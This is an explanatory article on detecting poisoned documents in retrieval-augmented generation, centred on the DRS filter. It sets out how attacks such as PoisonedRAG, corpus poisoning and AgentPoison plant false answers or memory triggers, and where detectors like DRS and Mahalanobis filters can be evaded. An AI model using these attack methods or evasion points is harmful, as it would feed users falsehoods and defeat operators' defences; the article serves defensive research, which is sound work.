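# Directional Relative Shifts (DRS): detecting poisoned documents in retrieval-augmented generation

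## How poisoned documents change what a RAG system answers

Directional Relative Shifts (DRS) is a method for detecting documents that an attacker has planted in the collection an AI system searches to answer questions. Xun Xian and co-authors proposed it in *Understanding Data Poisoning Attacks for RAG: Insights and Algorithms*, a submission to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They argue that effective planted documents differ from ordinary ones along directions in which ordinary documents vary little. In a separate paper, *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (2025), Xian, Wang and colleagues study a related problem and propose a closely related detector.

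The systems at risk use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model answers a question using documents fetched from a collection, the corpus. Developers adopt RAG because a language model on its own lacks information about events after its training data end, has gaps in specialised fields, and sometimes produces made-up information. RAG also lets an operator update the system by changing the documents, without retraining the model. Web search engines that write out an answer use RAG, as do many internal company assistants.

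### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the operator gathers texts (Wikipedia articles, news, financial filings, internal files) and usually cuts them into short passages. An encoder then turns each passage into an embedding, a vector of several hundred numbers. The encoder's training pushes the embeddings of related texts close together, so a passage about who runs OpenAI should land near other passages on that subject and far from one about volcanoes.

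When a question arrives, an encoder embeds it too, and the system compares the result with every stored embedding. A search component of this kind is a dense retriever. Many score a document d against a question q by the inner product of their embeddings:

s(q, d) = f(q) · g(d) = ‖f(q)‖ × ‖g(d)‖ × cos θ

Here f and g are the encoders for questions and documents (some retrievers use one encoder for both), the double bars stand for the length of a vector, and θ is the angle between the two vectors. Other systems divide out the lengths and rank by the cosine alone, which can change the ranking. For a question with embedding (1, 0), a document A at (0.8, 0.6) ranks above a document B at (1.5, 2) by cosine, 0.8 against 0.6. B ranks above A by inner product, 1.5 against 0.8, because its vector is longer.

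The retriever returns the K documents (often five) with the highest relevance scores. The system pastes them into a prompt with the question and an instruction to answer from the context, and the language model writes the answer. In basic RAG, no step checks who wrote a document or whether it is true, and the model uses whatever was retrieved as evidence.

### What the attacker can and cannot do

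Corpora often draw on sources that outsiders can write to. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) notes that an attacker could edit Wikipedia pages, post fake news, host a website that a crawler will pick up or, for a private corpus, act as an insider. It cites an earlier estimate, considered conservative by the researchers who made it, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia documents. Attacking a handful of questions requires far fewer documents.

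In this threat model, the attacker picks some target questions and a false target answer for each. The running example is the question of who heads OpenAI, with "Tim Cook" as the target answer. The attacker can add a few texts to the corpus but can't read the documents already there, alter the retriever or the language model, or query the language model. A text added under these conditions is a poisoned document, and a text that no attacker has written or altered is a clean document.

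Attackers differ in how much they know about the retriever. In the black-box setting, the attacker can neither inspect nor query it. In the white-box setting, the attacker has its parameters. This is plausible because many deployments use a retriever that anyone can download. NVIDIA's ChatRTX, for instance, uses a public one by default.

### Two conditions, and an attack that meets both

To change a RAG system's answer, a poisoned document must meet two conditions. It must score high enough against the target question to enter the top K, which Zou and colleagues call the retrieval condition. Once in the prompt, it must also lead the model to the false answer, which is the generation condition. Meeting one condition can make the other harder to meet. For example, a text identical to the question would be close to ideal for retrieval, but it contains no answer.

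PoisonedRAG avoids the conflict by using a separate part of the document to meet each condition. One part is a short passage, written by a language model, that presents the false answer as fact. The other brings the whole document close to the target question in embedding space. The black-box version uses ordinary language close to the question for this second part, while the white-box version optimises the wording against the retriever.

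Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three standard question-answering collections: Natural Questions (about 2.7 million texts), HotpotQA (5.2 million) and MS-MARCO (8.8 million). For each, they chose 100 questions with short factual answers and inserted five poisoned texts per question. Before the attack, the system answered 70%, 80% and 83% of the questions correctly. Under the black-box attack, with Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, it gave the attacker's answer to 97%, 99% and 91%. The white-box attack, which uses knowledge of the retriever's parameters, did no better, at 97%, 94% and 90%. The researchers suspect that its optimisation sometimes garbles the text a little, making it less persuasive.

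They also tried documents that satisfy only one of the conditions. The results for Natural Questions appear below. Since the attacker inserts five texts and the retriever returns five, the middle column is the share of retrieved texts that came from the attacker.

| Inserted text | Poisoned share of retrieved texts | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false passage alone | 48% | 69% |
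| An instruction to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 96% | 97% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 100% | 97% |

When the poisoned documents contain only the question, they fill the context but the attack almost never succeeds. The false passage alone achieves much of the attack's effect when it is retrieved, but on this corpus it often isn't. On HotpotQA, however, the false passage alone took 99% of the slots and the attack succeeded every time. This means that on some corpora, a well-written false passage on the right subject is similar enough to the question that the attacker needs no special effort to get it retrieved. A defense that looks for traces of such effort may then find none.

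Some features of the experiment make the attack look more effective. Each question had five poisoned texts and the system retrieved five documents, so the model usually saw no clean ones. The success rate falls when clean texts make up most of the context, but with 50 retrieved documents, at most five of them poisoned, the black-box attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions. The scoring also counted any reply that contained the target answer as a success. When the researchers read the replies themselves, the black-box success rate on Natural Questions dropped from 97% to 92% for GPT-4 but rose by a point for PaLM 2. All the language models in the main tests date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones may handle a suspicious context better.

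More elaborate pipelines are somewhat less vulnerable. Zou and colleagues ran the black-box attack against Self-RAG, in which the model learns to judge the passages it receives, and CRAG, which adds a separate evaluator of retrieved texts. Success on Natural Questions fell to 77% and 78%. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, a more recent paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, finds that earlier attacks can become much less effective when a system adds a reranker, an extra step that reorders the retrieved documents to keep the most relevant. Its title suggests, however, that reranking does not solve the problem. The 90% figures therefore describe a plain retrieve-and-answer system and are best read as an upper range for deployed ones.

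An operator would have trouble noticing the attack through routine accuracy checks because it rarely affects questions the attacker did not target. In a test of 1,000 such questions, the system retrieved a poisoned text for 0.3% in the black-box setting, and none of the answers changed. In the white-box setting, it retrieved one for 0.9%, and 0.4% of the answers changed.

### Attacks on retrieval at large and on agents' memory

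PoisonedRAG targets chosen questions, whereas the corpus poisoning attack of Zhong and colleagues (2023) aims to create texts that a dense retriever will return for many different questions. The attacker needs white-box access, because the method searches for strings whose embeddings are close to those of many questions. The strings are meaningless to a reader. When Zou and colleagues ran this attack in their own setup, the strings took between 97% and 100% of the retrieved slots on the three collections, but the language model gave the attacker's answer in only 1% to 3% of cases. The attack is therefore ineffective at planting a specific falsehood, though it can still crowd useful documents out of the context.

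AgentPoison, which Chen and colleagues published in 2024, attacks the memory of an agent rather than a reference corpus. An agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks in several steps, often storing records of past tasks and retrieving similar ones as examples to follow. The attacker adds a few harmful records to that memory and prepares a trigger, a short phrase that shifts the embedding of any request containing it close to those of the harmful records. The agent then retrieves those records and tends to imitate them, while requests without the trigger run normally. The attacker uses an embedding model to prepare the trigger but does not retrain the agent. Chen and colleagues tested agents for driving, question answering and health records, and found that a very small share of poisoned records was usually enough for the attack to work, with little effect on ordinary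 use.

The simpler attack, PoisonedRAG, also works against agents that look up information, and it needs no trigger in the user's request. Against an agent that alternates between reasoning and searching, the black-box version succeeded on 72%, 58% and 52% of the target questions on the three collections, well below its rate against plain RAG.

The strings in Zhong and colleagues' attack look like gibberish, AgentPoison's records cluster in an unusual region of embedding space, and a black-box PoisonedRAG text reads like an ordinary paragraph. A filter that works against one of these attacks may therefore not work against the others.

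### Perplexity and embedding length

Two simple filters predate DRS. The first uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a language model. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words), with p(wᵢ) the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it,

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) Σ log p(wᵢ) )

If a model gives each token in a text a probability of 1/20, the text's perplexity is 20. Random strings have much higher perplexity than fluent prose, so a defender sets a threshold and discards any text above it.

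Perplexity filtering is a sensible test for gibberish, but it has little to detect in PoisonedRAG, because a language model wrote the false passage and, in the black-box version, the rest of the document is normal text too. Zou and colleagues computed perplexity for all clean and poisoned texts in the corpus, then varied the threshold. Any threshold that flagged most of the poisoned texts (a high detection rate) also flagged a large part of the clean ones (a high false positive rate). The white-box texts were slightly easier to separate, presumably because the optimisation had made their wording less natural. The paper names OpenAI's cl100k_base as the model behind the scores, but that is a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens and assigns no probabilities, so it is unclear which language model produced the scores. This probably does not overturn the result, which is what one would expect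 given how the texts were produced.

False positives matter a lot at this scale. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of the Natural Questions corpus would discard about 26,800 clean texts to find the 50 poisoned texts that an attack on ten questions inserts.

The second filter measures the length (L2 norm) of a document's embedding, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Under inner-product ranking, a longer vector scores higher against every question it points even roughly towards, so an attacker who wants a text to surface for many unrelated questions has a reason to make its embedding long. A defender can measure the usual range of lengths among clean documents and flag any document whose embedding is longer.

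An attacker targeting one question does not need an unusually long embedding, only one that points in the right direction. Zou and colleagues did not test a length filter, but they did repeat their attack with cosine ranking, which ignores length. On Natural Questions, the black-box texts took 96% of the retrieval slots under both the original ranking and cosine ranking, and the success rate went from 97% to 99% with cosine. The black-box attack therefore does not depend on unusually long embeddings, and there is no particular reason to expect a length filter to catch it. The white-box texts took a smaller share of the slots under cosine ranking, with the largest drop on MS-MARCO, from 94% to 76%. Length may have contributed to some of their scores, although the experiment was not designed to test that.

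Other simple defenses did no better. Removing exact duplicates changed nothing, because each poisoned text has its own wording. Rephrasing the user's question before the search lowered the black-box attack's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%.

DRS relies on the direction in which a document's embedding differs from those of clean documents. Perplexity and the embedding's norm don't capture this direction, because perplexity is not computed from the embedding and the norm reduces several hundred coordinates to a single length.

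## Why effective poisoned documents may stand out in low-variance directions

Two embeddings can be equally far from the average clean document, but one may be ordinary and the other very unusual, because clean documents vary more in some directions than in others.

### Variance along a direction

A direction in embedding space can be represented by a unit vector u. The inner product u · x is the position of an embedding x along that direction. The variance along u is the average squared distance of all clean documents' positions from their mean. Its square root, the standard deviation, is roughly how far a typical clean document sits from the mean in that direction.

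The covariance matrix Σ holds this information for all directions at once. It is a square table with one row and one column per coordinate. The diagonal entries are the variances of the individual coordinates, and the other entries record how far two coordinates rise and fall together. The variance along any direction u is

uᵀΣu

The eigenvectors of Σ are perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, and each eigenvalue is the variance along its eigenvector. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue is the direction in which clean documents differ least.

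For example, suppose two coordinates each have variance 5 and their covariance is 4. The eigenvectors then point along (1, 1), with variance 9, and along (1, −1), with variance 1. Two documents displaced from the mean by (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both 2.8 units away from it, and neither has an unusual value in either coordinate. Only a test that uses the covariance can tell them apart, because the first has moved 0.9 standard deviations in its direction and the second has moved 2.8.

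### The claim and its background in backdoor theory

Xian and co-authors' central claim in the DRS submission is that more effective attacks shift embeddings along low-variance directions. If this is right, an attacker cannot easily make a document both effective and inconspicuous.

dblp's list of Xun Xian's publications did not include the submission in February 2026, but an earlier paper that Xian co-wrote contains a published theorem of the same kind. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2024) studies backdoor attacks, in which an attacker tampers with training data to plant a hidden rule in a model. The attacker adds the same vector η (the trigger) to a share ρ of the training examples and relabels them with a target class. The trained model should then assign the target class to any input that carries the trigger and treat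 ordinary inputs normally. The attack counts as successful if the poisoned model's error on both kinds of input is, up to a constant factor, no larger than a clean model's error on clean inputs.

The main assumption is that clean inputs become steadily rarer farther from their class centre in any direction, as in a Gaussian distribution. One term in the resulting error bound is the probability that a clean input lies at least a quarter of the trigger's length from its class centre along the trigger's direction. When triggered and clean inputs overlap, the training data give conflicting labels for the same region, so the model must misclassify some inputs there. A trigger avoids this conflict if it moves inputs to a region where clean inputs are very rare.

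For Gaussian classes with covariance Σ, Wang and colleagues prove that the best trigger of a given length lies along the eigenvector of Σ with the smallest eigenvalue. Even in that direction, the trigger's squared length must grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training examples for the attack to succeed. But if the clean data fill only a subspace, they have no spread in some direction, and any trigger along that direction succeeds, however short. The researchers use this result to explain why image triggers too faint for people to see can work.

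Their experiments give the theory qualified support. In a two-dimensional simulation, the error on triggered inputs was lowest when the trigger pointed in the low-variance direction. But this direction was also perpendicular to the line between the two class centres, so the simulation does not separate the effects of the two properties. The researchers also compared four existing attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. For each dimension, they divided the change that the attack caused by the standard deviation, which is close to what the name "directional relative shifts" describes. The three more elaborate attacks produced larger relative changes in low-variance dimensions than BadNets, which pastes a square patch onto the image. Dividing by a small standard deviation makes any change look large, so only the contrast with BadNets counts as evidence.

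Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, reached the same conclusion about direction with a different analysis. They studied linear classifiers trained on Gaussian data with covariance C, in the setting where the number of dimensions is comparable to the number of examples. For squared loss, they proved that the trained classifier's response to a trigger in direction v increases with

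vᵀ(λI + τC)⁻¹v

Here λ is the strength of regularisation (a penalty on large weights), τ is a positive constant that the data and the penalty determine, and I is the identity matrix. The expression is largest when v is the eigenvector of C with the smallest eigenvalue. They attribute this to the classifier having little signal in that direction to counteract the poisoned examples. The formula implies that the advantage fades under heavy regularisation, because a large λ makes the expression's value nearly equal in all directions.

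This result removes the ambiguity in the 2024 simulation. The triggers it compares are all nearly perpendicular to the difference between the classes, so low variance alone makes some of them more effective. The researchers found the same pattern in ResNet-18, a deep image network, although their proof covers only linear models.

The two papers agree on the trigger's direction, and their findings on its size are compatible, though they appear to differ. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, a brighter patch worked better, with success on CIFAR-10 rising from 51% to 99%. Flynn and colleagues found that success peaks at a moderate strength and then declines, but they varied the trigger only in the training data and kept the one used at test time fixed, whereas the 2024 theory uses the same trigger in both places.

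### What carries over to retrieval

Both theorems describe what a model learns from contradictory examples. In an attack such as PoisonedRAG, nothing is trained, the documents have no labels, and the question contains no trigger. The share of poison is also much smaller. The 2024 theorem on direction assumes a fixed share ρ of poisoned examples and leaves open the case where ρ approaches zero, whereas five poisoned texts among the 2.7 million in Natural Questions are about two per million. The theorems therefore do not establish the submission's claim for RAG.

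Wang and colleagues' analysis of backdoors partly connects to retrieval, because they include k-nearest-neighbour methods among the learners that fit their assumptions. These methods classify a new input by looking up the most similar stored examples, much as a dense retriever looks up similar documents. The analogy works best for AgentPoison, whose attacker wants requests with the trigger to retrieve the planted records and ordinary requests to miss them. These goals match the two goals of a backdoor. Placing the planted records in a region with few clean records serves both goals, and the attacker can reach such a region by moving a short distance from the clean records along a low-variance direction.

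PoisonedRAG needs empty space less, since its documents only have to outrank the clean ones for a chosen question. That still takes an unusually high score. If the relevance scores of 2.7 million texts followed a normal distribution, the cutoff for the top five would be about 4.6 standard deviations above the mean. But the clean documents that normally rank in the top five score that high too. A retrieved poisoned document is unusual compared with the whole corpus, but not necessarily compared with clean documents on the same subject. A detector needs some other difference to catch it without also discarding those clean documents.

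### Orthogonal augmentation

An ICML 2025 paper by Xian and colleagues, separate from the DRS submission, offers an explanation for that difference. The attack they study appends arbitrary text, such as fake personal records or treatment advice, to a target question and plants the result in the corpus. They tried 225 combinations of medical corpus, retriever, question set and appended text. Depending on the combination, the retriever returned the planted document among the top two results in 58% to 100% of cases. When GPT-4 rephrased the questions, the attack still had a success rate of about 80% in most cases.

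It is surprising at first that unrelated text does so little to spoil the match. The explanation that Xian and colleagues propose is a property of retrievers that they call orthogonal augmentation. Write q for the question, p for the appended text, [q ⊕ p] for the two joined together, and f for the encoder. If the embeddings of q and p are nearly perpendicular, then appending p moves the question's embedding by a vector v that is itself nearly perpendicular to f(q). The similarity then follows in two lines:

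f([q ⊕ p]) = f(q) + v, with f(q) · v ≈ 0

f(q) · f([q ⊕ p]) = f(q) · f(q) + f(q) · v ≈ f(q) · f(q)

The planted document therefore scores about as high against the question as the question would against itself. This result depends on the assumption that v is perpendicular to f(q), which has to be checked by measurement. The researchers appended three sets of texts to questions from MedQA, a collection of medical examination questions. They used Contriever, a general retriever, and MedCPT, a retriever trained on biomedical text. The middle column below gives the inner product of the question and the appended text as a share of the question's inner product with itself.

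| Retriever | Similarity of appended text to question | Angle between shift and question |
|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 93% | 99.1° |
| Contriever | 52% | 96.8° |
| Contriever | 15% | 92.5° |
| MedCPT | 95% | 97.2° |
| MedCPT | 82% | 98.9° |
| MedCPT | 70% | 95.9° |

All six average angles are close to 90°, and the shift changed the question's similarity score by less than 5% on average. It is unclear whether the score rose or fell. Angles above 90° imply a small loss of similarity, but the paper reports positive inner products for the same shifts, which would mean a small gain. The reported inner products may be absolute values.

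The Contriever results fit the stated property well, since the angle approaches 90° as the appended text becomes less similar to the question. With MedCPT, none of the appended texts was close to perpendicular to the question, yet the shifts were still nearly at right angles to it. This may have a more general cause. As Flynn and colleagues note, almost any two vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so a shift unrelated to the question would give much the same angle.

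The researchers measured the angles on MedQA, the question set where the attack works best, succeeding at least 95% of the time. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical research questions, it succeeded only about 60% of the time with Contriever. In many of the failures, the appended text probably pulled the embedding well away from the question. Xian and colleagues suspect that the attack does better on long questions because the added text changes their overall meaning less. If so, the right angle may hold only when the question makes up a substantial part of the document.

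### Does a right angle mean low variance?

A planted document ranks first only if the clean documents score lower, so Xian and colleagues also measured how close the five best clean documents came to each question. In Contriever's embedding space, the average angle between question and document was 69° to 72°, and the clean documents scored 15% to 28% of the question's similarity to itself. In MedCPT's, the average angle was 41° to 53° and the scores were 45% to 69%. With either retriever, a planted document can therefore lose some similarity to the question and still rank first.

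The width of this gap does not predict which retriever is easier to attack. Contriever has the wider gap, but in the textbook corpus the attack succeeded on BioASQ questions 60% to 64% of the time with Contriever and 93% to 99% with MedCPT.

From the gap, the researchers infer that clean documents tend to be perpendicular to the question. A poisoned document stays close to the question, so it should be perpendicular to the clean documents too. They therefore detect it with Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations from the mean in directions where the data vary less. The measured angles give this argument limited support, since 70° is some way from perpendicular and 41° is even further. The researchers also found an angle of about 70° between two random batches of MedQA questions, so an angle of that size does not indicate anything abnormal.

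A direction perpendicular to the question does not necessarily have low variance either. In a space of several hundred dimensions, all but one of the independent directions can be perpendicular to a given question, and clean documents vary a great deal along some of them. Orthogonal augmentation does not determine which of these directions the shift will follow.

It is more plausible that a shift can stand out without being concentrated in a low-variance direction, which is a weaker claim. Suppose clean embeddings have 100 dimensions, ten with variance 9 and ninety with variance 0.1. If a document's score is the sum of its squared deviations from the mean, each divided by that dimension's variance, a clean document scores 100 on average. A displacement of typical length spread evenly over all dimensions scores about 890, because far more of it lies in the ninety low-variance dimensions than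 is usual for clean documents. Text unrelated to the corpus might behave like this. A fluent false passage on the right subject might instead shift the embedding in the ways that clean documents already vary, in which case its score would not be unusually high.

There is also a difference between the shift that the ICML paper measures and the one that a detector would see. Orthogonal augmentation concerns the step from the question to the poisoned document, while a detector compares the document with the mean μ of the clean ones:

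f([q ⊕ p]) − μ = (f(q) − μ) + v

Only v is perpendicular to the question. Judging from the published averages, v is roughly 5% to 40% as long as the question's embedding, so most of the departure may come from the gap between the question and the clean documents. That gap could be large. For the MMLU medical questions and Contriever, clean retrieved documents had an average inner product of 0.98 with the question, with a standard deviation of 0.15, while the question's inner product with itself averaged 3.49. If the same spread held for a single question, a document whose inner product with the question was as high as the question's with itself would be about 17 standard deviations above the clean average.

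On this reading, the poisoned document stands out along the question's own direction because it resembles the question much more than a real answer does. That direction could have low variance among the retrieved clean documents, since the retriever selected them for similarly high scores. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025), which proposes a different detector, includes a plot consistent with this explanation, in which poisoned documents lie close to their target questions. The paper also warns that a classifier relying on embeddings alone may confuse poisoned documents with relevant clean ones. However, the plot covers only the two directions of highest variance, so it cannot show whether poisoned and clean documents separate in the low-variance directions.

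If this explanation is right, it applies to documents that contain the question or something close to it. A false passage planted without the question lacks this excess similarity but can still be enough for the attack to succeed, as on HotpotQA. The comparison also depends on which clean documents the defender collects. Similarity to a question varies little among documents retrieved for that question, but it varies more in a pool gathered for many questions, because most of those documents answer something else. The same poisoned document would therefore look less extreme in the larger pool.

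## How DRS scores and flags a document

DRS is an offline filter. It compares each document with a set of clean documents before anyone asks a question. The submission came without code. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, rebuilt the filter from the submission's Algorithm 2 and described its score in words rather than an equation. Their description makes the principle clear but leaves some details open. Xian and colleagues published the complete formula for the related ICML detector.

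### What the defender needs

The defender, usually the operator of the RAG system, needs the retriever's document encoder. Fitting the score doesn't require the language model that writes the answers or any examples of poisoned documents.

Both scores need an anchor set, which is a set of trusted clean documents that shows what normal embeddings look like. In the ICML paper, Xian and colleagues assume that the defender has chosen some questions to protect and already has clean documents associated with them. For DRS, Kumar and Sahaym took the 50 highest-ranked clean documents for each of 20 questions, up to 1,000 in all. The questions are used only to choose the anchor set, because neither score compares a document with a question. A clean document on a subject missing from the anchor set can therefore look as unusual as a planted one.

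Both methods assume that the anchor set is clean. If a defender gathers the top 50 documents for a question after an attacker has planted five texts aimed at it, up to a tenth of the anchor documents are poisoned. These documents increase the measured variance along their own direction, which makes a shift in that direction look more normal. They also affect the threshold. A threshold at the 95th percentile of the anchor scores flags at most 5% of the anchor documents, so if a tenth are poisoned, at least half of those pass, however unusual they are.

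### Finding the low-variance directions

The defender embeds the anchor documents and computes the mean μ and sample covariance matrix S of the embeddings. The low-variance directions are the eigenvectors of S with the smallest eigenvalues.

This step goes wrong if the anchor set is too small, because n documents can show variance in at most n − 1 independent directions, even if the population varies in more. In an earlier draft, Kumar and Sahaym used 199 documents with a 384-dimensional encoder, which left at least 186 directions with zero sample variance. The filter treated these as the lowest-variance directions, although their zero variance reflected only which documents were in the sample. It rejected 94.5% of the clean medical documents, against a nominal rate of 1%. After the researchers enlarged the anchor set to the size that Algorithm 2 specifies and corrected how they set the threshold,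 the filter rejected 3.5%.

The small eigenvalues of S can be inaccurate even when there are more anchor documents than dimensions. Suppose clean documents had variance 1 in all 384 directions, so that there were no low-variance directions to find. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on large random matrices, the eigenvalues of S would still range from about 0.02 to 3.5 with 500 documents, 0.14 to 2.6 with 1,000, and 0.65 to 1.4 with 10,000. Real embeddings have unequal variances, so some of the directions that DRS finds should really have low variance. But the reliability of the estimate depends on the number of anchor documents per dimension, as Kumar and Sahaym also point out. An encoder with longer embeddings therefore needs a larger anchor set.

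### Turning a shift into a score

For a new document with embedding x, the shift from the clean mean is x − μ. Its component along an eigenvector uⱼ is uⱼ · (x − μ). Dividing this component by the square root of the eigenvalue λⱼ gives the number of standard deviations between the document and the mean in that direction.

Kumar and Sahaym describe the DRS score as the shift along the low-variance directions. Under this description, the score could be calculated by dividing the shift in each of these directions by the standard deviation in that direction, squaring the results and adding them up. It could also be calculated using only the largest shift, or without the division. The description doesn't specify how many directions count as low-variance.

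The ICML detector does not require that choice, because its Mahalanobis distance includes every direction. In its basic form, the squared distance is

(x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ) = Σⱼ (uⱼ · (x − μ))² / λⱼ

Each term on the right is a squared number of standard deviations. An eigenvalue close to zero makes its term enormous, so a small sampling error in that eigenvalue can dominate the score. If any eigenvalue is exactly zero, S has no inverse and the score does not exist. With several hundred dimensions and a limited anchor set, both problems are likely. Xian and colleagues therefore replace S with a regularised matrix Σ_β:

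s(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ_β⁻¹ (x − μ)

Σ_β = (1 − β)S + (β Tr(S)/d) I

Here x is the document's embedding, μ is the mean of the anchor embeddings, S is their sample covariance, d is the number of dimensions and I is the identity matrix. The trace Tr(S) is the sum of the diagonal entries of S, so Tr(S)/d is the average variance per dimension. The defender chooses the shrinkage level β between 0 and 1.

Regularisation keeps the eigenvectors of S and changes each eigenvalue from λⱼ to (1 − β)λⱼ + β × (average variance). This moves the eigenvalues toward the average and keeps each one at or above β times the average, so the matrix has an inverse. However, it also overstates the variance of genuine low-variance directions, so shifts along them count for less.

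### An illustration in two dimensions

Suppose clean embeddings have two coordinates with mean zero and variances 4 and 0.04, so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.2. Document A lies at (2, 0) and document B at (0, 1). A is twice as far from the mean as B, but it is only 1 standard deviation away, while B is 5 standard deviations away. Their squared Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 25.

The average variance is 2.02. With β = 0.1, the two variances become 3.802 and 0.238, and the scores become about 1.05 and 4.2. The table below shows the effect of other values of β. Its last column gives the 95th percentile of clean scores, assuming clean embeddings follow a normal distribution.

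| β | Score of A | Score of B | 95th percentile of clean scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 25.00 | 5.99 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 16.72 | 5.07 |
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 4.20 | 4.23 |
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 2.29 | 4.36 |

Without regularisation, B's score is far above the threshold. At β = 0.1, it falls just below the threshold, so the filter misses B. Regularisation also lowers the threshold, but much less than it lowers B's score, because clean documents still vary as much as before in the other direction. Regularisation therefore weakens the signal from low-variance directions.

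In the published experiments, the effect was much smaller. Xian and colleagues raised β from 0.001 to 0.2 on two medical corpora, with three question sets each. The detection rate fell from 99% to 97–98% on the textbook corpus and to 95–96% on PubMed. It fell in all six cases, as the illustration suggests, but the standard errors are as high as 8 percentage points, so the size of the decline is uncertain. The effect may have been small because these poisoned documents differed from clean ones in many directions at once, so the filter could lose part of the signal and still catch them.

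Xian and colleagues recommend choosing β by cross-validation, fitting the score on part of the data and testing it on the rest, but they do not say what the test should measure. Picking the β with the highest detection rate would require examples of poisoned documents, and that β might work well only against the kinds of attack in those examples. A defender who has only clean documents could pick the β that best describes the variance of the held-out ones, but that value may not be the best for detection.

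### What each measure would miss

Adding a document C at (10, 0) to the illustration helps compare the measures. Like B, C is 5 standard deviations from the mean, but in the high-variance direction. The Mahalanobis column below uses no regularisation, and the last column gives the squared distance from the mean, in standard deviations, along the low-variance direction only.

| Document | Squared plain distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance | Low-variance direction only |
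|---|---|---|---|
| A (2, 0) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| B (0, 1) | 1 | 25 | 25 |
| C (10, 0) | 100 | 25 | 0 |

Plain distance weights every direction equally, so it ranks B as the most ordinary of the three. It would miss any poisoned document that differs only slightly from clean ones but in an unusual direction. A score restricted to low-variance directions detects B but scores C as zero, although C is just as rare among clean documents. An attacker could evade this score with text that differs from clean documents mainly along high-variance directions.

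The Mahalanobis distance catches both B and C here, but in a high-dimensional space it can miss a large shift in one direction because of the ordinary variation in all the others. For normally distributed data with a known covariance, clean documents in 384 dimensions have an average squared distance of 384, with a standard deviation of about 28. A shift of 5 standard deviations in one direction adds about 25, which is less than one standard deviation of the clean scores. If the defender counts only the 38 directions with the lowest variance, the clean average is 38 and the standard deviation is about 9. The same shift in one of those directions then raises the score by almost three standard deviations.

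This is an advantage for DRS if effective attacks move documents along low-variance directions, as the submission argues they do. If attacks move documents in other ways, it discards useful evidence. The restriction also makes the score depend entirely on the directions whose variances are hardest to estimate relative to their size.

### Setting the threshold

DRS flags a document if its score exceeds the 99th percentile of scores for clean documents. The ICML detector uses the 95th percentile. If new clean documents scored like the anchor documents, the false positive rate would be 1% for DRS and 5% for the ICML detector.

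However, new clean documents tend to score higher than those used to fit the score. According to Kumar and Sahaym, the DRS submission takes its percentile from the same documents it uses for fitting, and Xian and colleagues do the same in the ICML paper. The fitted covariance matches those documents' accidental features as well as their general pattern, so they look more normal than other clean documents.

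The error can be very large. For example, with normally distributed embeddings of 384 dimensions, 1,000 anchor documents and an unregularised Mahalanobis distance, the anchor documents' scores average about 384 and their 99th percentile is about 434. New clean documents average about 625, so the filter would flag nearly all of them. With 10,000 anchor documents, the average for new clean documents drops to about 400 and most of them pass. Regularisation also narrows the gap, because it stops very small sample variances from inflating the scores of new documents.

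A defender can correct for this by setting the threshold on clean documents that were not used to fit the score. Kumar and Sahaym did this in their version of DRS, using half of the anchor documents to find the directions and the other half to set the 99th-percentile threshold. This leaves fewer documents for estimating the directions, so the defender has to collect more to keep the same accuracy.

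### What happens to a flagged document

In the setting Xian and colleagues describe, the operator collects documents from public websites and screens them before adding them to the corpus. The operator leaves out any flagged document, so the retriever can't return it. The operator can also run the filter on an existing corpus and remove whatever it flags.

Kumar and Sahaym instead applied DRS to the ten documents retrieved for each question, to compare it with filters that work at that stage. DRS kept or removed each document before the language model would have seen it. It took under 0.4 milliseconds per question on an ordinary processor, while a perplexity filter took about 500. The perplexity filter has to run a language model over each text, whereas DRS only does some arithmetic on an embedding that the retriever needs anyway.

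A flag means that a document's embedding is unusual compared with the anchor set, not that the document is false or that an attacker wrote it. To avoid losing unusual but legitimate documents, an operator could hold flagged ones for human review, as long as the filter flags few enough for people to read.

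## How well the detection works and where it fails

Xian and colleagues report near-perfect detection with the ICML detector in almost all of their medical tests. But when Kumar and Sahaym rebuilt DRS and ran it on four corpora, it missed 70% to 85% of the PoisonedRAG texts. The studies used different detectors, attacks and anchor sets, so both results could be correct.

### The ICML detector on medical questions

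Xian and colleagues tested their detector on three medical corpora: about 126,000 textbook passages, 301,000 documents from the clinical reference StatPearls, and 2 million PubMed abstracts. They combined these with three retrievers and five question sets, and used their own attack to create the poisoned documents. The detector also filtered out more than 95% of the poisoned texts from another attack, PoisonedRAG, although the main text gives no false positive rate for that test.

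The attack in the main tests was probably easier to detect than most. Every poisoned document began with a complete question, often from a medical exam, and textbook passages and abstracts seldom begin that way. Some of the appended texts were passages written to answer general-knowledge questions, which would look odd in a medical corpus whoever added them. The detector may therefore have been separating exam questions from reference prose, or medical text from other text. Running it on an ordinary page of practice questions would be a useful check, because a detector that relies on such differences would flag that page too.

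The norm filter, which is much simpler than DRS, also worked with one of the three retrievers, Contriever. Xian and colleagues suggest this is because Contriever, unlike MedCPT, gives longer documents embeddings with larger norms. The filter may therefore have worked only because the poisoned and clean documents differed in length.

### DRS in an independent test

According to Kumar and Sahaym, the DRS submission remains unpublished. The submission evaluates DRS on PoisonedRAG in medical question answering and on attacks against agents. The only false positive rate it gives is the nominal 1% that follows from the threshold rule, so it does not show how many new clean documents DRS would flag.

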